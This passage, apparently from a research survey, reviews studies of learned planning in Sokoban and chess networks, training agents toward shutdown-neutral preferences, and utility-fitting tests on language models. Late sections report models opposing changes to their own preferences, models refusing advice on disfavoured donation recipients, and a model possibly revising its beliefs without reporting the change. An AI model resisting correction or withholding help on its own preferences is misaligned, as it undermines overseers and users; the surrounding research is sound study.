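The CoinRun and maze studies don't show whether a network considers possible futures. Researchers have learned more about this from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a simulator of the game or a search procedure. The network solved more levels when it had a few extra steps of computation before its first move, which suggested that it had learned to plan.

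Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this design. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. One probe predicted, for each square of the grid, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. As the network computed, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

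To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short route for the agent to walk and 200 with a short route for a box, each with a longer alternative. They then edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. The edits counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Route edited | Success by layer | Success with random edits |
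|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's path | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied another such network on harder levels and could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walked in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points with every step. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of these early circles disappeared. Its plans also improved faster during circles than at comparable moments. The agent seems to circle to gain time for planning. Finishing a level earns 10 points, so a four-step circle increases the expected score if it raises the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. An expected-utility maximiser would make this kind of trade,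 but the network may have learned when to circle without estimating the benefit.

Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network scored several complete plans and picked the best, though they had low confidence in this result. Their later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), helps explain how the network plans without doing this. It identified 59 channels that store the plan, each linked to one or more directions of movement. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen plan channels.

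The network builds a plan by activating squares next to the boxes and targets, then extending each path a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths would push the same box in different directions, they suppress each other until only the more strongly activated one remains.

This procedure doesn't calculate the reward for each path. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, so a longer path should have a lower value, but its length doesn't affect how strongly the network activates it. The agent usually takes a short path because short paths connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

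Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, which would make it a real example of something Hubinger and colleagues described as a possibility. The evidence that it searches is very good, but it is harder to say what objective it represents, because its preference for short paths is in the timing of the search and not in any score. If crossing some squares carried a larger penalty, this network would probably need retraining, whereas a maximiser that knew the new penalties would choose different paths immediately. Sokoban also involves no chance, so the studies can't show how a network would weigh probabilities.

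### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, combines its network with a search procedure written by programmers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network alone, which still plays very well when it picks a move in a single pass. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the network's activations on the altered board, one square at a time, into its run on the original board.

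The most revealing square was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Copying in the activations for that square typically reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to turn a 50% chance into 13%. On a logarithmic scale, this effect was more than three times as large as the biggest effect from any unrelated square. A simple probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy. So in these positions the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one.

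Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested whether the network compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles in which the network didn't clearly favour either of two first moves. Disrupting the later part of one line often made the network more likely to play the first move of the other, as we would expect if it were comparing them. Cruz also found weak signs of the player's fourth move inside the network. But the network relied on different components in different kinds of positions, such as those with and without an upcoming checkmate, and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

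Even when the look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer ranked highest. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. When the researchers changed the activations to make the network's play less cautious, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

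The network also has a second output that estimates the chances of winning from a given position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. If we ignore draws and set the utility of a win at 1 and a loss at 0, the probability of winning is an expected utility, so the network chose the worse option by its own estimates. It doesn't have these estimates when it chooses, because its input is only the current board. The researchers entered the later positions separately. The full engine does examine later positions, and Sandmann and colleagues found that it recovers the winning moves with enough search. The mechanistic claim is closer to the truth for the engine, where programmers built in the comparison, than for the network alone.

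The training objective did not cause the problem. When the researchers ran the original training procedure on these puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of the weight on the winning move. Most likely, cautious moves worked well in the games the network trained on, and it kept favouring them in unusual positions. Puzzles exaggerate the problem because puzzle collections contain many positions where the best move looks reckless. In a more general set, the network solved 88.6% without help.

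### Training for incomplete preferences

All these networks learned from ordinary rewards. Elliott Thornley, who argued that a competent agent can have gaps in its preferences, has proposed training AI systems to have such gaps. If a system has no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, it has no reason to resist shutdown. It should still have preferences between outcomes in which it is shut down at the same time, or it would be useless.

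*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in small grid-based games. The agents could make a game longer by moving onto certain squares. The researchers wanted the agents to choose each possible length with equal probability, which they call neutrality, and to perform well whichever length came up, which they call usefulness. They used a reward that shrinks for a given length the more often the agent has already chosen it.

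A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose games can be short or long, playing well earns 1 point, and each earlier choice of the same length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Over four games, an agent that always chooses the long game earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44 points. An agent that chooses either length with equal probability earns 3.71 on average. If it can't remember earlier games, it can't alternate between the two lengths, so choosing at random is the best it can do.

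The trained agents came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. An agent exactly indifferent between short and long games might also choose at random, but it would always choose the long game if that game then offered slightly more reward, like the dollar added to the egg. Cullen and colleagues measured performance relative to the length of the game, so adding reward to the long game gives their agents no reason to stop choosing at random.

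This is the clearest example so far of training a network towards incomplete preferences. The agents maximise their total reward over a series of games, but the reward for one game depends on what they chose in earlier ones. No fixed utility function over single games would make an agent randomise evenly between the two lengths regardless of what was available at each. The result shows that incomplete preferences are compatible with competence in a very simple world. The researchers had to design a special reward to produce these preferences, so the result doesn't show that they will arise by accident. The gridworld agents are also not the powerful kind that Yudkowsky asked Thornley for.

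### From games to larger networks

The Sokoban and chess studies show that training can produce search over possible futures even when nobody builds it in. None of the studies found a network that scores whole plans on one fixed scale and always acts on the result. The networks may not work that way, or the methods may have missed it, because a probe only finds what researchers think to look for.

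The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, the maze network 3.5 million and the chess network 109 million, while large language models have many billions. Games are also easier to study because researchers can look for cheese or a planned move in the activations for a particular square, whereas a goal such as being helpful doesn't correspond to any square. Jenner and colleagues warn that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models, and that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

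Some of the findings have parallels in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Danny Halawi and colleagues, who gave models examples with wrong answers. The correct answer to a new question was often readable in the middle layers, but later layers replaced it with a wrong one. One large difference is that a language model that reasons in writing can write out several options, compare them and revise its choice, so part of its search happens outside any single pass through the network.

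## Choice tests on language models

Language models can answer questions, so researchers have tested them much as psychologists test people, by offering them pairs of options and checking whether the answers fit a utility function. Models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can ask one the same question thousands of times, each time in a fresh conversation, so it can't remember its earlier answers and stick to them.

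### From answers to utilities

Much of this work follows the method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*. They describe two states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", ask the model which it would prefer, and tell it to reply only "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, because the model can't say it has no preference. The answer may depend on which option comes first, so the researchers ask each question in both orders and pool the answers.

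Suppose a model compares a parrot with a kayak. It picks the parrot in 9 out of 10 answers when the parrot comes first and in 5 out of 10 when it comes second, so pooling the two orders gives 70% for the parrot. A model that always answers "A" picks each option in a pair 50% of the time, so pooling makes it look indifferent between all the options.

The next step is to fit a Thurstonian model, which is a random-utility model with bell-shaped noise. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one answer to the next, with an average of μ(x) and a standard deviation of σ(x), and the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. So

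P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the parrot has an average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and the kayak has 0.5 and 0.8, the difference in averages is 0.5 and the square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. Since Φ(0.5) = 0.69, the formula predicts that the model will pick the parrot 69% of the time, close to the 70% in the example.

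The researchers find the values of μ and σ that best fit all the answers together. Each outcome must keep the same μ and σ in every pair, so even the best values may fit poorly. The formula also rules out cycles, because it predicts that the model will choose the outcome with the higher μ more than half the time. The researchers test the fit by predicting the model's choices on pairs left out of the fitting.

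### The first large result

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 500 outcomes and 23 language models. Larger models had more definite preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. For three outcomes drawn at random, the chance of a cycle was below 1% in the largest models. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Goldstein argues that predicting text leads to cyclic choices, but such choices were rare in these models.

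The outcomes on this list ranged from owning a kayak to a fall in global poverty. A noisy chooser will seldom produce a cycle among outcomes that differ so much in value, so a low cycle rate is easier to achieve with this list than with some others.

The researchers also offered lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as a whole and compared it with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. The gap was smaller in larger models, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of particular Democrats winning, weighted by their chances.

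The fitted utilities depend on how reliably a model picks one outcome over another, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's depend on which lotteries it accepts. The four axioms don't require the two scales to agree, so the test is stricter than the axioms in this respect, and a close match is more impressive than it may seem. But a small average error doesn't show that a model obeys the independence axiom, because a small error can reverse a choice between lotteries of nearly equal value, and one such reversal is enough to produce Allais's pattern.

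Another test used open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many options, but a maximiser would name that option almost every time.

Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between saving different numbers of lives in different countries, then fitted a curve a ln(N) + b for each country, where N is the number of lives saved. They inferred that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. The exchange rate summarises many separate answers as if the model were maximising a utility function, and nothing inside the model need correspond to it.

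The models' answers about time fit a single utility function less well. GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums up to five years later, and a hyperbolic curve described its choices much better than an exponential one. Larger models had fewer preference cycles, but hyperbolic curves fitted their choices better than those of smaller models. People and other agents that discount hyperbolically can abandon their own plans as a reward gets closer, like the animal in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model.

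### Improving an option by degrees

If someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether language models follow this principle. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier list and had a language model write three worse and three better variations of each, giving seven versions ranked from worst to best. A second language model checked the ranking. The models under test then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, ten times in each order of presentation.

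As an option improves, its share of wins against a given statement should never fall. Shares of 20, 35, 50, 60, 75, 85 and 95% pass the test. If the fifth share were 55% instead of 75%, the whole series would fail. Each model produced 3,000 such series, and its score is the percentage that passed:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
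| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

"Reasoning" here means that the model writes out its thoughts before answering. It raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered the score of GLM-4.5. Model size predicted scores poorly. The mid-sized GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full model, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning.

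When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so the failures aren't due to disagreement about which version is better. A model may therefore prefer the improved A to A, and A to B, yet prefer B to the improved A. Such cycles are easier to find on a ladder than among 500 unrelated outcomes because neighbouring steps are close in value.

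The scores make the models look less consistent than they are from one step to the next, because a series fails if it dips even slightly at any of its six steps. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a score of 41.3% would mean a dip at about 14% of steps, and 58.6% would mean a dip at about 9%. Most series also rose overall, and a model's choices at some steps helped to predict its choices at others.

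A model can also pass when its choices don't depend on the improvements. If it always picks the fixed statement, the improved statements' share of wins stays at zero, so it never falls. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score but the smallest share of series with a clear upward trend (58%). Reasoning also raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models while reducing their share of clearly rising series. A consistent agent would also produce a flat series if the fixed statement were far better or far worse than every statement on the ladder. Flat series are therefore not evidence of inconsistency, though they are a weak test of consistency.

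Ajayi and colleagues also report that models did worst on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that the models have absorbed people's disagreements about these subjects. This is plausible, but only one of the 100 ladders was about religion and only three were about personal freedom.

Ladders might also reveal incomplete preferences, since they resemble Thornley's trick of adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg. If a model has a gap between two options, slightly improving one shouldn't settle the choice. Choosing each of several consecutive steps half the time would suggest a gap, but a model that always answers "A" would produce the same result.

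### Does coherence grow with capability?

Wang, Lobanova, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, support the view that it does. They had 20 models choose tasks and carry them out. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. Most of the questions came from Quora. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks, such as a job in real estate or in retail, and began work on it.

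On the questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67). Nearly all the models liked explaining concepts, disliked recommending products, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. In a third experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Most were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Developers probably did not train for this deliberately, because many customers want AI to do tedious work.

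This need not contradict the finding that larger versions of GPT-5.4 were not reliably more coherent, because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in a random order and counted cycles in the raw choices. A model that always picks the first option will then appear to choose at random, and a quarter of its triples will be cycles. Some models came close to this. On the professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of about 257 to 1. Ajayi and colleagues pooled both orders, so a model with the same habit would appear indifferent between the options.

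When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because choices that form a cycle are incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable, because a seller who controlled the order of the offers could exploit a position bias. But some of the improvement with capability in the unfiltered results comes from a weaker position bias, which is different from having better-organised values.

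In this sample, the six least capable models all answered without reasoning, and the six most capable all had reasoning available. Models with reasoning had much smaller position biases, with average odds of about 1.7 to 1 compared with 3.8 to 1 for the rest. Ajayi and colleagues, by contrast, compared different sizes of GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning setting. If reasoning causes much of the improvement, we would expect both results.

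The range of models also matters. Wang and colleagues included several generations, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, while the three sizes of GPT-5.4 belong to one generation. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that this makes the small ones more coherent.

The most likely explanation is that more capable models are less swayed by the order of the options and have fewer cycles among clearly different options, partly because more of them reason before answering. Nobody has shown that increasing a model's size alone also removes the finer inconsistencies that ladders reveal. Researchers could learn more by running both tests on one broad set of models, with reasoning on and off.

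### Gambles and the four axioms

Most of these experiments involve no risk, so they can't test the continuity and independence axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. For completeness, they presented the options in both orders and required the same choice each time. For transitivity, they looked for cycles in the model's preferences. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched from the certain $20 to the gamble only once. For independence, they checked whether a model that preferred one option to another still did so after both were mixed with the same third option.

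Models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often than models that didn't. However, the prompts for continuity and independence included an instruction to the model to maximise its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction and can multiply will pass, so the tests of these two axioms largely measure those two abilities.

Their other experiments didn't tell the model what to aim for. In one, the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble whose expected value was 5 to 15% higher or lower. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched to the gamble almost exactly where its expected value exceeded the sure sum. It weighted outcomes by nearly their stated probabilities and showed little loss aversion, so expected value described its choices better than prospect theory would. Without reasoning, the tested models' choices often hardly depended on expected value.

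Most of the same models avoided unknown odds. Given a choice between an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls and an urn with an unknown mix, they chose the first nearly every time, though drawing a red ball won the same prize from either. Tak and colleagues describe this aversion to ambiguity as far stronger than is usual in people.

By itself, this choice is compatible with maximising expected utility, because a model that assigns red a lower probability in the unknown urn should avoid that urn. Ellsberg's contradiction appears only if the model also avoids the unknown urn when black wins. If the model assigns both urns the same chance of winning, even a tiny preference for known odds would make it choose the known urn every time, so the result shows that the preference is consistent but doesn't show how strong it is.

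The models' buying and selling prices were more clearly inconsistent. Their minimum selling price for something like a mug was lower than their maximum buying price, whereas people's is usually higher. For an expected-utility maximiser, the two prices of something so cheap should be almost the same.

### Models that answer without reasoning

Models that don't reason first tend to avoid risk. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios by replying with a single letter. They point out that a language model scores every possible next word or word fragment and turns the scores into probabilities with the logit formula. The scores for "A" and "B" can therefore stand for the utilities of the two portfolios.

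This equivalence holds for every model and prompt, so it can't show that a model has stable preferences. It has the same weakness as a utility function that awards a robot one point for each twitch. The useful test is whether the same portfolios get consistent scores across questions.

The language models maximised expected utility to some extent. The order of their preferences was fairly stable, though the strength was not. Every model preferred portfolios with a higher return and less risk, and most rarely showed cyclic preferences. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Those odds should stay the same if a model has fixed utilities and logit noise. When two portfolios were identical, models also often favoured the one labelled with a particular letter.

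To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the utility of a portfolio with average return m and standard deviation s is

V = m − β(s² + m²),

with returns in per cent. A larger β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio returns 8% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With β = 0.003, the estimate for Qwen 3, the utilities are about 7.1 and 8.9, so the model should pick the riskier portfolio. With β = 0.011, the estimate for Ministral 3, they are about 4.8 and 0.5, and it should pick the safer one. All 12 models had a positive β. Two customers who delegate the same investment decision to different models could therefore end up with quite different portfolios.

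In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) inferred utility curves from decisions about work. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. Before deciding whether to accept a contract, it estimated its chance of success. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model would succeed at half of them, but every model was overconfident.

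For each level of profit w, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold p such that the model accepted a contract if its estimate was above p and declined if it was below. Such thresholds matched nearly all the decisions. At the threshold, a maximiser is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w).

If the threshold is 75% at every level of profit, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(−1) = −3 and u(2) = 1.33. Barkan and colleagues found that utility always rose with profit and that all the models were risk-averse. They concluded that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their overconfident estimates.

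The evidence for this conclusion is that the thresholds are consistent. The rising curves add no further evidence, because the equation produces a rising curve from any thresholds between 0 and 100%. The man who takes his umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50% would also pass the test, though he never compares utilities.

The curves also can't be read literally as utilities of money. If the threshold is 75% at every level, each extra dollar adds a third as much utility as the one before. Counting the first dollar gained as 1 unit of utility, all possible gains add up to at most 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + … = 1.5, while losing a dollar subtracts 3. A model with this utility function would refuse a coin toss to win a billion dollars or lose one dollar, which is a more extreme form of Rabin's problem.

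There are two simpler explanations for the high thresholds. First, the prompt instructed models to maximise profit, which implies a threshold of 50%, but also to decline any contract if they weren't confident of succeeding. Second, a model that has learned from its failures may discount its own estimates. If contracts that it rates at 80% succeed only half the time, refusing anything below 80% is sensible for a risk-neutral agent. For example, after several contracts Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer offers, although its stated confidence fell only a little. Its decisions alone can't show whether it was risk-averse or had corrected its beliefs without reporting the change.

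### Whose utility function is it?

The small reasoning models followed expected value closely, while the models that had to answer immediately were risk-averse. One likely reason is that reasoning models can calculate expected values before they choose.

A model that writes down each prize, multiplies it by its probability and picks the option with the larger total appears to do what the mechanistic claim describes. Written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to how a model reached its answer, but expected value predicts the choices well. Expected-utility theory may therefore describe a reasoning model better than it describes most people, at least for gambles with stated odds and sums of money.

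It doesn't follow that the model has a utility function of its own. The prompt gives the sums of money, and the model learned the rule for combining them from textbooks. An accountant can likewise calculate the expected profit of a client's project perfectly without wanting the profit. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem are similar, because they supply the probabilities and someone else supplies the goal.

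Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model wrote in its reasoning that, as an AI, it had no personal preferences and couldn't receive money, and concluded that it should reply "Indifferent". It then answered $30. The answer looks like a preference for more money, but the reasoning was mostly about what the questioner wanted to hear.

The risk attitudes were also easy to change. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act like a frightened person, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble had a higher expected value. Fear changes people's choices too, and a person's utility function could depend on her mood. But if one sentence in the prompt can change a model's attitude to risk, a utility curve fitted without that sentence describes the model's default behaviour rather than a fixed goal.

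Lotteries over outcomes without a price are better evidence of a model's own utilities than lotteries over money. Nobody specifies how much better a fall in global poverty is than a kayak, so the model has to supply the values itself. The experiments by Mazeika and colleagues are therefore more relevant than correct calculations with dollars, although the match they found with expected utility was only approximate. A stronger test would estimate utilities from choices between sure outcomes, use them to predict choices between lotteries, and check whether they still predicted the model's choices when the wording changed or the model had to act.

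### Coherence as a training target

Andrews, who uses representation theorems to check models' answers, proposes training models to be more coherent by adding a penalty for axiom violations to the training objective. For example, developers could ask a model to choose between each pair of three options and penalise it if its choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. They wouldn't need to decide which option was best, because the penalty depends only on whether the choices are consistent with one another.

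Buchanan and Foster's last experiment suggests that such training could work, at least for a narrow set of choices. They chose a value of β and trained Llama 3.1 8B until the difference between its scores for two portfolios matched the difference in utility. With a target of 0.0045, the trained model's choices on new portfolios gave an estimate of 0.0046. With a target of 0.0001, which is close to risk-neutral, the estimate was 0.00009. Both versions also treated identical portfolios more equally than the original model did. This method specifies the model's preferences as well as making them consistent, whereas a penalty for violations would not specify which consistent preferences the model should have.

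A penalty would directly affect only the kinds of choice that appear in training. Models that produce hardly any cycles among unrelated outcomes can still fail on ladders, so passing one test of coherence does not guarantee passing another. A model could also reduce the penalty by adopting a crude rule, such as always taking the option with more money. The training might also make a bad set of preferences more consistent.

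Developers who want to correct a model later have a reason to be careful about making its preferences more coherent. Omohundro predicted that systems with a utility function would protect it from modification. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences, especially strong ones, had been reversed. These were only answers to forced choices, and the models didn't resist any actual change.

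If developers adopt such penalties, a model's coherence will depend partly on that choice. A highly coherent model would then be weak evidence that capability alone produces maximisers, and researchers would need models trained without the penalty to test that idea.

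## Do measured preferences guide what models do?

If a language model maximised expected utility, the utilities fitted to its answers would also predict how hard it works for different outcomes. A model that consistently chooses saving 60 pandas over saving one cockroach should take more care over a job that pays to save the pandas than over one that pays to save the cockroach. Wang and colleagues found that capable models choose between tasks fairly consistently, but that doesn't show whether a model will work harder for an outcome it prefers.

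Whether a maximiser would work harder depends on how much the effort lowers its utility. Suppose extra care raises a writer's chance of winning a prize by 10 percentage points but lowers her utility by 0.1 units. If the prize is worth 2 units more to her than no prize, the better chance of winning adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 units of expected utility, which is more than she loses, so the extra care is worthwhile. If the prize is worth only 0.5 units more, the better chance adds just 0.05 units, so the extra care isn't worthwhile. But if effort doesn't lower her utility, she should do her best for any prize that is better than none. It isn't obvious that careful writing lowers a language model's utility.

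### Writing for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven language models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. They first fitted utilities to each model's forced choices between outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people or animals, or enacting a certain policy. The utilities predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

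The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons with other changes to the prompt:

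| Version tested | Compared with | Share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and no model did reliably better work for its preferred outcomes on any of the four tasks. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes didn't change this, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote their essays.

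One possible explanation is that the models were already doing their best, which seems to be true on standard tests. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, Ackerman's account of the project, reports that even a very strong appeal for effort didn't raise scores on science, mathematics and programming benchmarks. But this explanation doesn't fit the writing results, because telling the models to try hard produced better work. High-ranked outcomes did no better than the ordinary prompt, which the instruction to try hard easily beat. For the same reason, the models weren't behaving like a writer who doesn't mind effort and wants every prize.

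The models may also not have believed that anyone would fund the outcome. Ackerman replies that harmful outcomes affected the work even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. But a model trained to avoid helping with biological weapons might write worse whenever a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes anyone would fund the outcome. The written reasoning is better evidence, though not conclusive. The prompts also included an instruction to focus solely on the topic, which may have encouraged the models to ignore the prize.

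The one exception was when the gap in utility was largest, where the version for the preferred outcome won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman traces this to policies, because models seem to have done worse work for the policies they ranked low. A maximiser might do this too, since it might regard a policy it opposes as worse than nothing and prefer to lose the competition. Even the lowest-ranked animal rescue, by contrast, may be better than nothing. Fitted utilities don't show which outcomes are worse than nothing, because they have no natural zero.

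These results count against using fitted utilities to predict how hard a model will work, but they don't rule out that the model maximises something else. If it valued following the user's instructions far more than any cause a sponsor could fund, it would respond to the request for effort and ignore the cause. A questionnaire about causes would then have missed most of what it valued. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the strongest models available, or people. An unpaid person might not write a noticeably better essay for a preferred charity either.

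### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences show up in some behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five models from two unnamed developers. The models compared 72 possible donation recipients in pairs and ranked 36 of them directly. The two methods gave nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

In separate conversations, the researchers posed as users who wanted advice on where to donate, without telling the models to act on their preferences. All five models recommended the recipients they preferred, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

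The advice is weaker evidence for a guiding utility function than these correlations suggest, because "Which of these do you prefer?" and "Which of these should I donate to?" are similar questions. A model could answer both from the same associations without trying to achieve any outcome. The refusals are more interesting, because a user who asks about an unpopular recipient gets less help and may not know why.

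To measure performance, Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to yes-or-no reading questions would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. The model with the strongest positive effect got 88.9% right for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Slama and colleagues found no significant effect on harder tasks, which took several steps and used tools such as web search. But these tests covered only ten recipients per model, so they could have missed a small effect.

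Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a user needs a task done. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that produce consistent rankings but have little influence on work. Unlike the second explanation, the first implies that preferences should have more effect in models with less helpfulness training. The researchers also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the study provides little evidence on whether a model that deliberates would act on its preferences.

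*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar gap in games. It compares the preferences that models reveal in standard one-off questions with those that best explain their play in strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and the environment in the questions than in the games. The environmental result held for every model. Concern about unequal payoffs was close to zero in both settings. If a model had one utility function over these outcomes, it would weight them the same way in both. But a game also requires a model to guess what its partner will do, so mistaken guesses could explain part of the difference.

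Another approach is to infer preferences from decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then find the weights on each kind of error that best explain its decisions. For example, a model that recommends treatment whenever the chance of a disease is above 20% acts as if missing the disease were four times as bad as treating a healthy person. This is closer to a test of expected utility than the writing competition is, because the same weights have to fit decisions made at many probabilities. A good fit would support the as-if claim but not the mechanistic one.

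### Pursuing a goal that someone else sets

Developers mostly want models to pursue goals that users give them, so a model might be close to a maximiser of whatever goal is in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities for such a goal. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]),

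where R is the agent's return on the task, R₀ is the return from acting at random, and R* is the best return the agent could get with the abilities it has. Fully goal-directed behaviour scores 1 and random behaviour scores 0.

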